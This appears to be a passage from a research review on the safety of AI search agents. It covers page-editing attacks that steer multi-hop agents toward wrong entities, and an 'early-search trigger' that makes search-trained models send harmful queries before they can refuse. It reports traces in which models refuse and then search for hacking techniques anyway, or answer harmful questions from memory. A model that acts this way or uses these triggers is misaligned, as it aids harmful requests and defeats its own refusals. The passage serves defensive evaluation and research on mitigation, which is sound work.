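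The experiment tested three question-answering models on 7,405 questions. The strongest, SAE, fell from 67.7% exact matches to 43.0%. DFGN, which its designers had presented as reasoning step by step along a graph of entities, fell further, from 55.9% to 25.6%. The weakest model fell from 42.5% to 29.9%. Training on altered examples made the models more robust. Since the paragraphs were fixed, a mistake on the first hop couldn't change what the model read for the second. The experiment therefore measured how easily a model misreads a hop, but not the further damage a search loop can do.

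Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Generative Search Engine on Adversarial Factual Questions*, put the attack in the user's request and tested hosted products, including Bing Chat, PerplexityAI and YouChat. They started with true statements from Wikipedia and extended them hop by hop. For example, a statement about London's O2 Arena might add its sponsor, then the sponsor's industry, and finally a false location for the parent company's headquarters. Across eight systems and settings, these chains led to a wrong response 43.2% of the time, compared with 36.6% for a single added detail. Access to search gave no clear protection. Bing, which ran on GPT-4, failed on 34.7% to 39.7% of the chains depending on its mode, compared with 36.2% for GPT-4 without search.

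Zhou and colleagues attacked agents that search in a loop, testing them on three-hop questions about companies or medicines. They edited pages to make a wrong but related entity more prominent, without adding any instructions or false statements. One question was which drug reverses the active ingredient of Pradaxa. The correct answer is idarucizumab. After edits that made warfarin, a different anticoagulant, more prominent, the agent looked up how to reverse warfarin and answered vitamin K.

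One paper models the agent's choice of entity as a weighted sum of relevance and prominence, without claiming that a language model computes such a sum. The agent chooses the wrong entity when that entity's weighted lead in prominence exceeds the right entity's weighted lead in relevance. This formula predicts that the attack should work better when the two entities have similar relationships to the subject. In tests, the attack led the agent to a wrong entity in 95.8% of cases where the relationship was the same and 68.8% where it was distant.

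For a whole chain, they give a simple formula. If *pᵢ* is the probability of a wrong turn at hop *i*, then

P(at least one wrong turn) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

If the chance of a wrong turn is 30% at each of three hops, the chance of at least one wrong turn is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. This formula assumes that wrong turns at different hops are independent. Zhou and colleagues also count the chain as corrupted after any wrong turn, which ignores the possibility that the model recovers.

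Their own measurements suggest that the agent sometimes recovers. Against GPT-5.1, the attack produced a wrong turn on 120 of 144 questions (83.3%) but changed the final answer on only 91 (63.2%). If every changed answer followed a wrong turn, 29 of the 120 wrong turns, about a quarter, did not change the final answer. The conditions behind these rates favored the attacker. The researchers used questions that the agent answered correctly without interference, chose pages that contained a plausible wrong entity, and could revise their edits over six rounds while watching the agent's searches. In the main test, they also made sure the agent received the altered page.

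### An illustration of exposure

The same arithmetic shows how the chance of meeting an unreliable page grows with the number of searches. Suppose that 4.3% of search results are unreliable, the share of sampled Google results that a model flagged as probable content farms for Dong and colleagues. Suppose also that results are independent of each other and that each search returns three. The chance that *n* searches return at least one unreliable result is then

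1 − (1 − 0.043)³ⁿ.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of real risk. A content farm's page may be shallow but not false, and a model may ignore it. Independence is the least realistic assumption, because low-quality pages probably cluster around certain topics and the searches in one run tend to be related. The table's last column shows the case where all the unreliable results are in a tenth of topics and all of a run's searches fall within one topic. Unreliable results make up 43% of results in those topics, so the overall average is still 4.3%.

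| Searches | Results | At least one unreliable, if independent | At least one unreliable, if clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12% | 8% |
| 2 | 6 | 23% | 10% |
| 4 | 12 | 41% | 10% |
| 8 | 24 | 65% | 10% |

If unreliable results are independent, an agent that searches four times is more than three times as likely to meet one as an agent that searches once. If they cluster by topic, the number of searches matters less, because the agent will probably meet an unreliable page in its first search on a bad topic and won't meet one on a safe topic however often it searches. Real multi-hop runs probably fall between these cases, since a question can lead from one topic to another.

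### Whether later searches correct earlier ones

More searching also gives a model more chances to find out that a page is wrong. A search agent can check a surprising claim against other websites before relying on it, as a person might. On this view, a single retrieval is more dangerous because the model has to answer from whatever it gets the first time.

The numbers above can be used to estimate how many mistakes an agent with four searches would have to correct to match the error rate of an agent with one. Assume that an agent is equally likely to be misled whenever a run contains an unreliable page, and that an agent with only one search can't correct itself. If the searches are independent, the agent with four would have to undo 70% of the resulting mistakes, since 41% × 0.30 is about 12%. In the clustered case, it would have to undo only 18%.

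There is some evidence that a search loop can correct its mistakes. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a question on which an older system pursued the wrong television network, repeated the same useless search four times and then made up an answer. PRO-Step uses a second model to judge each step, which caught the invalid intermediate conclusion early, and the agent changed course and found the correct chain. However, the example was chosen to show the method's strengths, and the improvement came from checking the steps, since further searches alone didn't help the older system.

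A model can find the right fact and still not use it. Hu and colleagues found that 32% of the 200 wrong responses they examined contradicted themselves. When asked whether a 2019 esports final had taken place in Busan, Bing said yes and then correctly placed the event in Paris.

Extra retrieval can reduce accuracy even when no one has planted malicious text. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) compares fetching more passages at every hop with fetching them only where a predictor indicates that a needed fact is missing. On three-hop MuSiQue questions, fetching more at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1% from the baseline, while targeted retrieval raised it by 2.1%. The paper attributes the loss to unnecessary passages that misled later steps. Fetching more at every hop worked better on two-hop questions, and both methods gave similar large gains on four-hop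 questions.

Dong and colleagues found that forcing an agent to search more often lowered the attack success rate. They planted a page only in the first search, so their experiment can show later searches correcting that page's influence, but it leaves out the added exposure to malicious pages that more searching brings on the open web.

An experiment to separate the two effects would have to vary the number of searches and the number of planted pages independently. In one group of runs, the first search would return a single planted page, and zero, two, four or six searches with clean results would follow. Exposure would be the same in every run, so any fall in wrong answers would come from the later searches. A second group would measure the effect of exposure by keeping the number of searches fixed and varying how many of them returned a planted page. A third group would show which effect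 is larger overall by giving every search the same chance of returning a planted page, as in the illustration.

The experiment would also need runs in which irrelevant text of the same length replaced the clean results, because a false page might lose influence just by becoming a smaller part of the context. Researchers would have to record whether each later query returned to the hop with the planted page or moved on to the next one. In the Ramírez Pech example, six more searches about Brazil would leave the answer wrong, while one more about his party could correct it. If most corrections came from searches that returned to an earlier hop, developers would gain more by making agents recheck the entities they carry forward than by changing the number of searches.

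## Comparisons of models before and after search training

The usual rewards for search training don't depend on whether a query is harmful, so the training could unintentionally change how a model handles harmful requests. Yang and colleagues tested for this by comparing instruction-tuned models before and after search training. The search-trained models still refused most harmful requests, but an early-search trigger, which makes a model search before it can refuse, led them to send harmful queries. Yang and colleagues report that search safety fell by up to 68.6%. Much of that fall comes from the trigger itself. Search training adds a smaller share, which is harder to determine.

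### Models, requests and scores

Yang and colleagues started with instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2 with 3 billion. They trained them with PPO or GRPO on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, then tested them with either the 2018 Wikipedia collection or Google as the source. For comparison, they also gave search training to base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been instruction-tuned.

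The harmful requests came from four public benchmarks: AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and HarmBench. The researchers drew 1,170 at random and set 299 of them aside for a separate evaluation. Each request is a single sentence on a subject such as cybercrime, social engineering or fake news.

The model judge's published scores for refusal, answer safety and search safety are averages, so a refusal score of 92.5 doesn't mean the model refused 92.5% of requests. A model that refused just as often but less firmly would score lower.

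The paper's first version reports that one person rated 50 responses to check the judge. The current version gives the number as 100 but reports the same correlations and agreement rates. The first version's sample contained 88 queries, for which the person's average search-safety score was 22.0 and the judge's was 25.3. This gap of about three points is small compared with a fall of 50 points, but it is as large as some of the differences between models discussed below. The comparison still holds if the judge is equally lenient to both models.

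### Refusal without a trigger

Search training left refusal almost intact. The table gives the scores of the two smaller models before and after it.

| Model and source | Refusal before | Refusal after | Answer safety before | Answer safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Wikipedia | 91.8 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 7B, Google | 95.8 | 91.1 | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3B, Wikipedia | 96.2 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 96.2 |
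| Llama 3B, Google | 98.8 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 96.2 |

Yang and colleagues cite the Wikipedia refusal scores, which rose slightly, but the Google scores fell slightly. Answer safety fell in all four rows, by only 0.7 to 4.0 points. After the same search training, the base models scored only 38.5 (Qwen) and 31.0 (Llama) for refusal with Wikipedia, so most of the refusal in the search-trained instruct models comes from their earlier instruction tuning.

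After refusing a request, a search-trained model is often cautious in its queries too. It may offer something harmless instead and search for that, as Qwen did when it looked up the consequences of money laundering. But in one trace, search-trained Qwen refused to help someone break into a bank's website, offered to discuss better security, and then searched for hacking techniques anyway.

Llama did this more often. Its refusal score with Google was 97.2, but its search-safety score was 37.5, and it sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases. A test that measured only refusals would have rated it very safe. Yang and colleagues infer that some unsafe searching emerges during training. However, their results table gives no search-safety scores for the untriggered instruction-tuned models, so it can't show how much of this harmful searching is new.

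### Searching before refusing

Yang and colleagues used five variants of the early-search trigger, which moves the search earlier in the response. In two, the user's request asks the model to begin by searching. In the other three, the researchers write the first words of the response, and one of these starts with a refusal before moving to a search. They also tried two openings that agree to help without starting a search, to test whether a cooperative tone alone would have the same effect. The next table shows the search-trained models' scores with Wikipedia, with ranges where a row covers two variants.

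| Condition | Qwen refusal | Qwen answer safety | Qwen search safety | Llama refusal | Llama answer safety | Llama search safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| User asks for a search first | 71.5–79.4 | 64.9–78.6 | 28.8–38.8 | 79.2–89.1 | 80.6–88.3 | 14.3–26.2 |
| Response begins with a search | 71.8–76.7 | 65.4–73.1 | 22.7–29.4 | 74.0–79.3 | 70.9–73.2 | 12.6–13.5 |
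| Response begins with a refusal, then a search | 92.5 | 70.9 | 46.0 | 93.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 |
| Response begins by agreeing, no search | 79.9–85.1 | 71.3–83.4 | 60.0–64.3 | 78.0–84.5 | 73.1–85.6 | 25.2–25.5 |

Including a request for a search in the prompt worked nearly as well on Qwen as controlling the first words of the response. An ordinary user could therefore produce much of the effect through a chat window.

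Early search affects Qwen's queries far more than a cooperative tone does. An agreeable opening lowered search safety by 8 to 12 points, while the four triggers that make the model search before any refusal lowered it by 34 to 50. The contrast is weaker for answers, where the longer agreeable opening lowered Qwen's safety to 71.3, below its level under two of the five search triggers. Yang and colleagues write that the triggers consistently outperform agreeable openings, but this fits Qwen's queries better than either model's answers.

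With the trigger, the models mostly searched for what the user had asked. Yang and colleagues measured how similar each query was in meaning to the request, on a scale where 1 means identical. The trigger raised this similarity from 0.62 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.91 for Llama.

A refusal at the start didn't prevent harmful searching. When the researchers wrote a short refusal and then opened a search, Qwen's refusal score stayed at 92.5, but it scored 46.0 for search safety and 70.9 for answer safety. Yang and colleagues suggest that a short refusal does less to redirect the search than the longer refusals the model writes itself, which usually propose a harmless alternative.

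One harmful query also tended to lead to more. In the paper's money-laundering example, the instruction-tuned Qwen model responded to the trigger with a safe search and stopped, while the search-trained model sent three harmful queries, each about a different stage of the process. In other traces, the search-trained model found the results too general and searched again with a more specific query, a behavior that would help it answer a trivia question.

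The first version of the paper also reports a test in which models had to make ten searches before writing anything else. Qwen's answer safety fell to 50.9 and Llama's to 59.0. Llama's queries usually became harmless after the first three to five, and in one published trace the model ended by refusing. Its average search safety therefore rose from 12.6 with one forced search to 34.8 with ten, even though its answers became less safe. Averaging over all the queries in a run can hide a few harmful ones at the start that are enough to affect the answer. Asking for ten searches without forcing them had much less effect, because the models didn't comply. Qwen made about two more searches than before, and Llama about half a search more.

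An unsafe query alone may give little new help to someone who wants harmful pages, since that person can type the same query into a search engine. The fall in answer safety matters more in practice, because the agent combines information from the pages and fills gaps from its training. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much of the harmful content in the answers came from the retrieved pages and how much came from the models' training.

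### What the 68.6% figure compares

The abstract states that search safety falls by up to 68.6% relative to the instruction-tuned models. The published scores point to a different comparison. With Wikipedia search, search-trained Qwen scored 72.3 without a trigger and 22.7 under the most effective one, and

(72.3 − 22.7) / 72.3 = 68.6%.

The paper's 69.6% for Llama matches that model's fall with Google, from 37.5 to 11.4. Both percentages compare a search-trained model with and without the trigger, so they measure how well the trigger works on that model. They don't show what search training changed, because an instruction-tuned model might react to the trigger in the same way.

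Isolating the effect of training requires applying the trigger to both the instruction-tuned and the search-trained models. Yang and colleagues did this, and they report that the search-trained models scored lower in both families and at all four sizes. They give exact scores for the triggered instruction-tuned models later in the paper, as the baseline for experiments on the models' internal activations.

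| Search safety | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-trained, no trigger | 64.7–72.3 | 37.5–41.3 |
| Instruction-tuned, with trigger | about 36–37 | about 22–28 |
| Search-trained, with trigger | 21.5–46.0 | 11.4–29.6 |

The instruction-tuned models already send fairly harmful queries when the trigger makes them search first. Their untriggered scores are missing, so these estimates use the untriggered scores of the search-trained models instead. With that substitution, the trigger accounts for about 36 of the 50 points lost for Qwen, and search training accounts for the other 14. For Llama with Google, the trigger accounts for roughly 10 to 16 of the 26 points lost.

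Even this split probably overstates the effect of training, because it uses the trigger that worked best on the search-trained model. Averaged over all five variants with Wikipedia, search-trained Qwen scores 33.1, only 3 or 4 points below the instruction-tuned model, and under some variants it scores above 37. Search-trained Llama averages 15.9, 6 to 12 points below its instruction-tuned counterpart.

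These differences are rough because the test sets differ. The 36.1 for instruction-tuned Qwen comes from 271 requests, while the 72.3 and 22.7 for the search-trained model already appear in the first version of the paper, which tested 299. A precise estimate would require giving both models the same requests, trigger and source. The evidence supports the claim that search training makes triggered searches less safe, but not a fall of two thirds.

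The first version gave an even larger figure, 82.4%, because it used another formula:

(score without trigger − score with trigger) / (score without trigger − score of the search-trained base model).

On this scale, 100% means the trigger makes the model's queries as harmful as those of a model without instruction tuning. The base Qwen model scored 10.7 with Wikipedia, so the same loss of 49.6 points becomes 49.6 / 61.6, or 80.5%. The rounded scores for Google give 81.8%, slightly below the published maximum. The current version divides by the full starting score instead, so its lower percentage doesn't mean the models behaved more safely. Neither formula includes the score of an instruction-tuned model given the trigger.

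The labels may have contributed to the confusion. The first version called the search-trained models "IT-search", short for instruction-tuned and then trained to search. Its chart captions describe Qwen's successive queries as falling below IT-search, meaning the search-trained model without a trigger. The corresponding captions in the current version name the instruction-tuned counterpart instead. If the charts didn't change, they too show the effect of the trigger and are little evidence of the effect of training.

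### The answer reward and refusal

Yang and colleagues explain the result as a conflict between two stages of training. Instruction tuning favors refusing or redirecting a harmful request, while search training favors queries that stay close to the question. When the model can write a refusal first, instruction tuning usually determines what it searches for. The trigger removes that step, so the model searches for what the user asked.

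To test this, Yang and colleagues saved copies of the models at intervals over 200 training steps. In both model families, accuracy on 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset rose while search safety under the trigger fell, as their explanation predicts. But any gradual side effect of training would produce a similar pattern, and they cite earlier findings that further training on harmless text can make a model less cautious. A useful control would be a model that receives the same reinforcement learning on the same questions without a search tool. If its queries under the trigger became just as harmful, the cause would be further training in general.

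As a second piece of evidence, models trained with GRPO sent more harmful queries under the trigger than models trained with PPO. Yang and colleagues think this is because GRPO gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, so it strongly reinforces queries that copy the question. But they also allowed four searches per question in GRPO training and only two in PPO training, so the GRPO models may have become more willing to search because they had more practice. Training both with the same search limit would distinguish between these explanations.

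The conflict seems avoidable, since the penalty that Yang and colleagues later added to the reward restored most of the lost caution without reducing accuracy. The model can apparently learn to write good queries for trivia without learning to copy harmful requests, if the reward distinguishes between the two.

### Newer models and deployed products

The study used open models from 2024, and developers have since released several newer generations. Its results don't show how a current model would respond, particularly one whose developer included harmful requests in its search training. Yang and colleagues also report only one training run for each setup. Runs with different random starting conditions can produce somewhat different models, so a gap of three or four points, like Qwen's average above, could be partly chance. Chance is less likely to explain the whole result, because the gap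 has the same direction across four sizes and two algorithms.

Every request was one sentence that stated its harmful purpose openly. A real user might spread a request over several messages or describe it as research, which could make the models more or less cautious. The tests also left out safeguards that a commercial product may add. A filter that checks each query before it reaches the search provider might work well on the triggered queries, because they are so similar to the requests. It would probably work less well on later queries about a single technical step, which can look harmless on their own.

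### Retrieval weakens refusal without search training

Giving a search tool to a model with no search training can also make it refuse less, so search training can't fully explain why search agents are unsafe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found that a single retrieved document, even a safe one, could significantly change a model's safety behavior. Adding more documents made harmful answers more likely. They also tested whether models could extract answers from documents. Gemma-7B refused 22.2% of these tasks, while ten other models refused between 0.2% and 4.7%. Some of Gemma-7B's apparent caution about harmful requests was therefore probably difficulty in using the documents.

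*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models without retrieval to the same models in agents that searched Wikipedia or the web. None of the models had received extra training to search. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the models refused in one of the two test sets, with separate figures for the two web agents.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia agent | Web agents |
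|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55%, 82% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88%, 88% |
| Gemma3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78%, 83% |
| Mistral0.3-7B | 95% | 81% | 79%, 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89%, 85% |

Fewer refusals didn't always mean much more harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest, Llama's responses fell from 4.96 to between 4.81 and 4.88, and Qwen's from 4.91 to between 4.14 and 4.27. On both sets of harmful prompts, every agent still refused more often than the version of its model with refusals deliberately removed. The abstract's claim that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than models with refusals removed fits some of the results on biased prompts better.

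Yu, Stroebl and colleagues then varied how much a Llama agent retrieved. One search returning one document produced most of the change, and four searches returning ten documents each added little. They conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its amount or accuracy. But the agents, unlike the plain models, also had instructions to search and summarize, which could themselves make a model treat a harmful request as a task to complete. The researchers list this as a possible cause, and the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of the document. Adding safety instructions raised the Llama Wikipedia agent's refusal rate from 86% to 97% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 85% to 76%.

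Their measure of accuracy is also incomplete, because it counts how often the agent found the right documents for a set of fact-checking questions but doesn't record whether the documents returned for a harmful request contained anything useful for carrying it out. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled what the documents contained by supplying them. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions. Each model answered with no documents, with documents that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents.

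All five models gave the most harmful responses when the answer was in the documents and the fewest when the documents were random, so extra text alone doesn't explain the loss of caution. Some of the safety in the random condition was superficial, because models declined by saying the documents lacked the information. An agent in a search loop can look for the missing information by searching again, as search-trained Qwen often did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

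Most of the models stayed near their usual level of harmful responses when given documents that were on topic but didn't contain the answer. The main exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the models that Yang and colleagues trained. It refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When it had related documents, its response noted that they didn't contain the answer and then gave one from memory. Qwen may be unusually easily influenced by retrieved text, so its scores may not be typical.

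Models can also refuse harmless questions when the retrieved documents contain harmful material, as *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes. A lower refusal rate is therefore not always worse, and researchers need to test harmless requests as well. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues did this with 250 harmless prompts and found no significant change in safety scores.

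The timing of the search may explain why Yang and colleagues' models kept refusing without the trigger, while the agents in the other study refused less. The search-trained models usually refused before searching. An agent that searches first decides whether to refuse after reading the results and beginning the task. The early-search trigger puts a search-trained model in that position.

But retrieved text can't explain everything Yang and colleagues found, because a model writes its first query before any results arrive. Llama usually sent only one query per request, so its search-safety scores mostly reflect text it wrote before reading any documents. With the trigger, those scores were still lower after search training than before. If that difference remains on matched requests, the training is its most likely cause.

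## Experiments that change a model's activations or its training reward

Comparing models before and after search training can show that their behavior changed. To find what changed inside them, Yang and colleagues examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They found a pattern that affects how safe the next query is, then repeated the training with a penalty on that pattern. The penalty restored search safety to the level of the instruction-tuned models, but that level is itself low under the early-search trigger. Two other groups sharply reduced harmful answers by including harmful requests in the training.

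### A direction for query safety

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers can treat this list as a position in a space with that many dimensions. If two kinds of text tend to produce different positions, subtracting the average position of the first kind from that of the second gives a direction from the first to the second.

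Yang and colleagues took the activations at the search token, the marker that opens a query, just before the model writes the query's first word. They tried three directions. The request direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. For the trigger direction, they compared harmful requests with and without the early-search trigger. The refusal direction comes from earlier research, which found that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses. Yang and colleagues couldn't compute a trigger direction for the instruction-tuned Llama because without the trigger it usually refused harmful requests outright and rarely searched.

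They then steered the instruction-tuned models, before any search training, by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the models wrote. They used 271 harmful requests and the trigger. Without steering, the models sent 267 queries.

| Model | Direction | Layer | Size of push | Search safety | Queries rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | None | – | – | 36.1 | 78 |
| Qwen 7B | Trigger | 14 | 1, toward safe | 43.4 | 99 |
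| Qwen 7B | Trigger | 14 | 2, toward safe | 64.5 | 158 |
| Qwen 7B | Trigger | 14 | 1, toward harmful | 29.8 | 67 |
| Qwen 7B | Refusal | 26 | 2, toward safe | 66.5 | 178 |
| Llama 3B | None | – | – | 27.6 | 57 |
| Llama 3B | Request | 20 | 2, toward safe | 54.5 | 132 |
| Llama 3B | Request | 20 | 2, toward harmful | 18.8 | 38 |

With the trigger direction, Qwen kept the structure of its queries but often framed them more safely, adding phrases such as "legal consequences of" to about 22% of them and "ethical implications of" to about 17%. The judge rates such queries as safer, but they can still lead to harmful pages, as in Zhan and colleagues' kidnapping example.

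The refusal direction gave Qwen a slightly higher search-safety score, but only because the model wrote refusals instead of search queries. Steering Qwen along the request direction at layer 26 had a similar problem, since the model sometimes skipped the search and produced garbled text. A high search-safety score can therefore come from a model that has stopped searching properly.

In Qwen, the trigger direction at layer 14 is nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction, so moving the activations along one barely changes their position along the other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model represents what to search for separately from whether to refuse. This would help explain how a model can write a refusal and then send a harmful query.

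Near-orthogonality is weak evidence that the two directions are separate, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in thousands of dimensions. The effects on the text are more convincing, since one direction reworded the queries and the other replaced them with refusals. The separation may be less clear in Llama, because its best results came from the request direction. In Qwen, that direction overlapped considerably with the refusal direction at layer 26 (cosine similarity of 0.55, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical).

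### What steering shows about cause

Steering changes the activations but leaves the request, the trigger and the model's weights as they were, so the change in activations must have caused any change in the queries. Steering toward the harmful end made the queries more harmful in both models, and in Qwen, steering half as strongly had a smaller effect. If steering only disrupted the model's writing, it would probably make the queries less useful to a wrongdoer whichever direction the researchers steered.

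The evidence that search training makes queries less safe by moving the model along the same direction comes from projections, not from this result. A projection measures how far a set of activations lies along a direction. After 200 steps of GRPO training, both models' projections reached about 2.5 times as far toward the harmful end as those of the instruction-tuned models. Search safety under the trigger fell over the same steps.

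Projections are only observations, and training changed many other things in the models at the same time, so the shift could accompany the harmful queries without causing them. The 2.5-fold ratio is also hard to interpret because it depends on how far from zero the instruction-tuned models started. Yang and colleagues measured the shift at layer 28 in Qwen and layer 24 in Llama, but their steering tables cover other layers and show the best results at layers 14 and 20.

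A more direct test would shift a search-trained model's activations back by the amount that training had moved them. If its queries became as safe as the instruction-tuned model's, the shift would account for the whole loss of safety. If they recovered only partly, training must also have made the model less safe in some other way.

### A penalty on the projection

Yang and colleagues next put the direction into the training reward:

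r = r_task − λ × max(0, ĥ · d).

The task reward r_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. ĥ is the vector of activations at the search token, and d is the direction toward harmful queries, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product, ĥ · d, is the projection. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents a negative projection, which is on the safe side, from earning a bonus. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty and is 16 in the main results.

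Suppose activations had only three numbers and d were (0.6, 0.8, 0). If one attempt at a trivia question has ĥ = (0.28, −0.16, 0.947), its projection is

0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0 × 0.947 = 0.168 − 0.128 = 0.04.

With a correct answer, this attempt's reward is 1 − 16 × 0.04 = 0.36. Another attempt with ĥ = (−0.20, 0.10, 0.975) has a projection of −0.12 + 0.08 = −0.04, so it is not penalized and its reward for a correct answer is the full 1. If both attempts answered the same question correctly, GRPO would make the second attempt's text more likely and the first attempt's text less likely. A projection of 0.0625 would cancel the entire reward for a correct answer.

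A projection of 0.04 is realistic. Yang and colleagues trained the models only on harmless questions, yet 9.7% of Qwen's queries and 13.6% of Llama's fell on the harmful side, with an average projection of about 0.04. That was enough for the models to learn from. About 65% of Qwen's projections were positive in the first 25 training steps, but fewer than 1% were by step 50.

The activations in the formula come from a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model, which processes each attempt up to the search token. The penalty therefore depends on whether the frozen copy's activations before the query resemble those that precede a harmful search, and not on the words of the query, which come later. The model in training can lower the penalty by changing how it reasons before it searches. It's less clear why this would make queries safer when the trigger leaves no room for reasoning before the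 search, but the results suggest that it does.

The calculation adds only 0.3% to the computation in each training step. The frozen copy has to process the text just once, whereas a judge model would have to write an assessment of each query.

As a control, Yang and colleagues repeated the training with a random direction in place of the real one, and search safety didn't recover. All 30,016 training queries had a negative projection on the random direction, so the penalty was always zero and the run amounted to training without one. The control does suggest that nothing else in the setup explains the recovery. Yang and colleagues also take it as evidence that the specific direction matters and not just the presence of a penalty, but a stricter control would use an unrelated direction that penalized about as many attempts as the real one.

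Adding 8,000 harmful requests to the harmless training questions gave no further benefit. After training on harmful requests alone, with the penalty but no reward for correct answers, the model no longer worked as a search agent because it either stopped searching or sent the placeholder word "query".

The next table compares the instruction-tuned models with models that received search training and the penalty, all under the trigger.

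| Score under the trigger | Qwen, instruction-tuned | Qwen, trained with penalty | Llama, instruction-tuned | Llama, trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 75.3 | 74.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Answer safety | 74.8 | 74.3 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| Search safety | 37.0 | 39.7 | 22.5 | 24.8 |

The penalty restored search safety with little loss of accuracy on trivia, though Llama's refusal score ended 4.4 points below its starting level. The restored level of search safety is still poor, since Llama's average is just below 25, which corresponds to a "very harmful" query on the judge's original five-point scale. The penalty prevents search training from making triggered searches worse, but it doesn't make the models resist the trigger.

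Yang and colleagues test the penalty only against the trigger that revealed the problem. An attacker who knew about the penalty could look for inputs that keep the projection on the safe side while the query stays harmful. They leave such adaptive attacks as an open question.

### Rewarding safe answers and safe queries

Zhan and colleagues trained on harmful requests from the start. Their SafeSearch method mixes 79,168 trivia questions with 12,204 requests from WildTeaming, a collection of harmful prompts that often use role-play or other tricks to get past refusals. For a trivia question, the reward depends on the answer. For a harmful request, a judge model scores the answer and each query, and the reward is

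0.5 × (answer score + 0.01 × query score).

A harmful answer scores −1.5. A safe answer scores 1 to 4 for helpfulness. A bare refusal gets 1, and an answer that offers a useful alternative gets 3. Each safe query adds 1 to the query score and each unsafe query subtracts 3.5, with later queries counting slightly less. Four possible outcomes with at most one query compare as follows.

| Response to a harmful request | Answer score | Query score | Reward |
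|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses without searching and offers nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Sends a safe query, then offers an alternative | 3 | 1 | 1.505 |
| Sends an unsafe query, then offers an alternative | 3 | −3.5 | 1.483 |
| Sends an unsafe query, then gives a harmful answer | −1.5 | −3.5 | −0.768 |

The reward is much higher for helpful alternatives than for bare refusals. It is nearly the same for safe and unsafe queries when the answers are equally good.

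Zhan and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5 agents that could search the 2018 Wikipedia up to three times. They used 500 prompts from WildTeaming, plus 919 from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB) and 313 from StrongREJECT, two sets of mostly plain harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to each set that were harmful. Helpfulness is averaged over the safe answers on StrongREJECT, and accuracy is the percentage of exact matches on HotpotQA. All the search training in the table used PPO.

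| Version | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | Helpfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 | 2.15 | 19.7 |
| Agent without search training | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 2.19 | 28.1 |
| Trained for correct answers only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 2.24 | 38.3 |
| SafeSearch | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.65 | 39.8 |
| SafeSearch without query scores | 8.9 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.36 | 37.7 |
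| SafeSearch without helpfulness scores | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.70 | 38.5 |
| SafeSearch without either | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.61 | 37.0 |

SafeSearch reduced harmful answers by more than 90% on all three sets without reducing accuracy. Rewarding safe answers alone was enough to achieve this (last row), but the resulting model mostly gave bare refusals. Rewarding helpfulness as well made the answers more useful but also more often harmful. Adding the query scores removed most of that added harm, which is a large effect for such a small term in the reward. The effect is probably not due to chance, because every positive weight tried for the query scores gave better results than a weight of zero.

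The smaller, 3-billion-parameter model improved less. Compared with training for correct answers only, SafeSearch lowered its rate of harmful answers from 51.4% to 14.3% on RRB and from 63.5% to 15.0% on StrongREJECT, but only from 88.6% to 48.9% on WildTeaming.

The judge model GPT-OSS-20B provided the training rewards and also judged the answers in these tests, so the agent may have learned to score well with that judge in particular. GPT-OSS-20B's labels matched human safety labels on 89.1% of 192 answers, while Claude Sonnet 4's matched on 94.3%. When Zhan and colleagues had Claude judge the 7-billion-parameter agent, the measured share of harmful answers rose to 7.2% on RRB, 5.9% on StrongREJECT and 15.7% on WildTeaming. These rates are still about 80% to 85% lower than after training for correct answers only. But Claude rated the safe answers no more helpful than before on StrongREJECT,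 and slightly less helpful on the other two sets.

In their baselines, search training did not always reduce safety. Training for correct answers with GRPO instead of PPO left the 7-billion-parameter agent somewhat safer than the untrained agent. Harmful answers fell from 29.1% to 23.0% on RRB and from 27.3% to 20.0% on StrongREJECT. Yang and colleagues, however, found GRPO worse than PPO under the trigger. Zhan and colleagues penalized drift from the starting model more heavily with GRPO, which may have preserved more of that model's safe behavior.

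### Correcting individual steps

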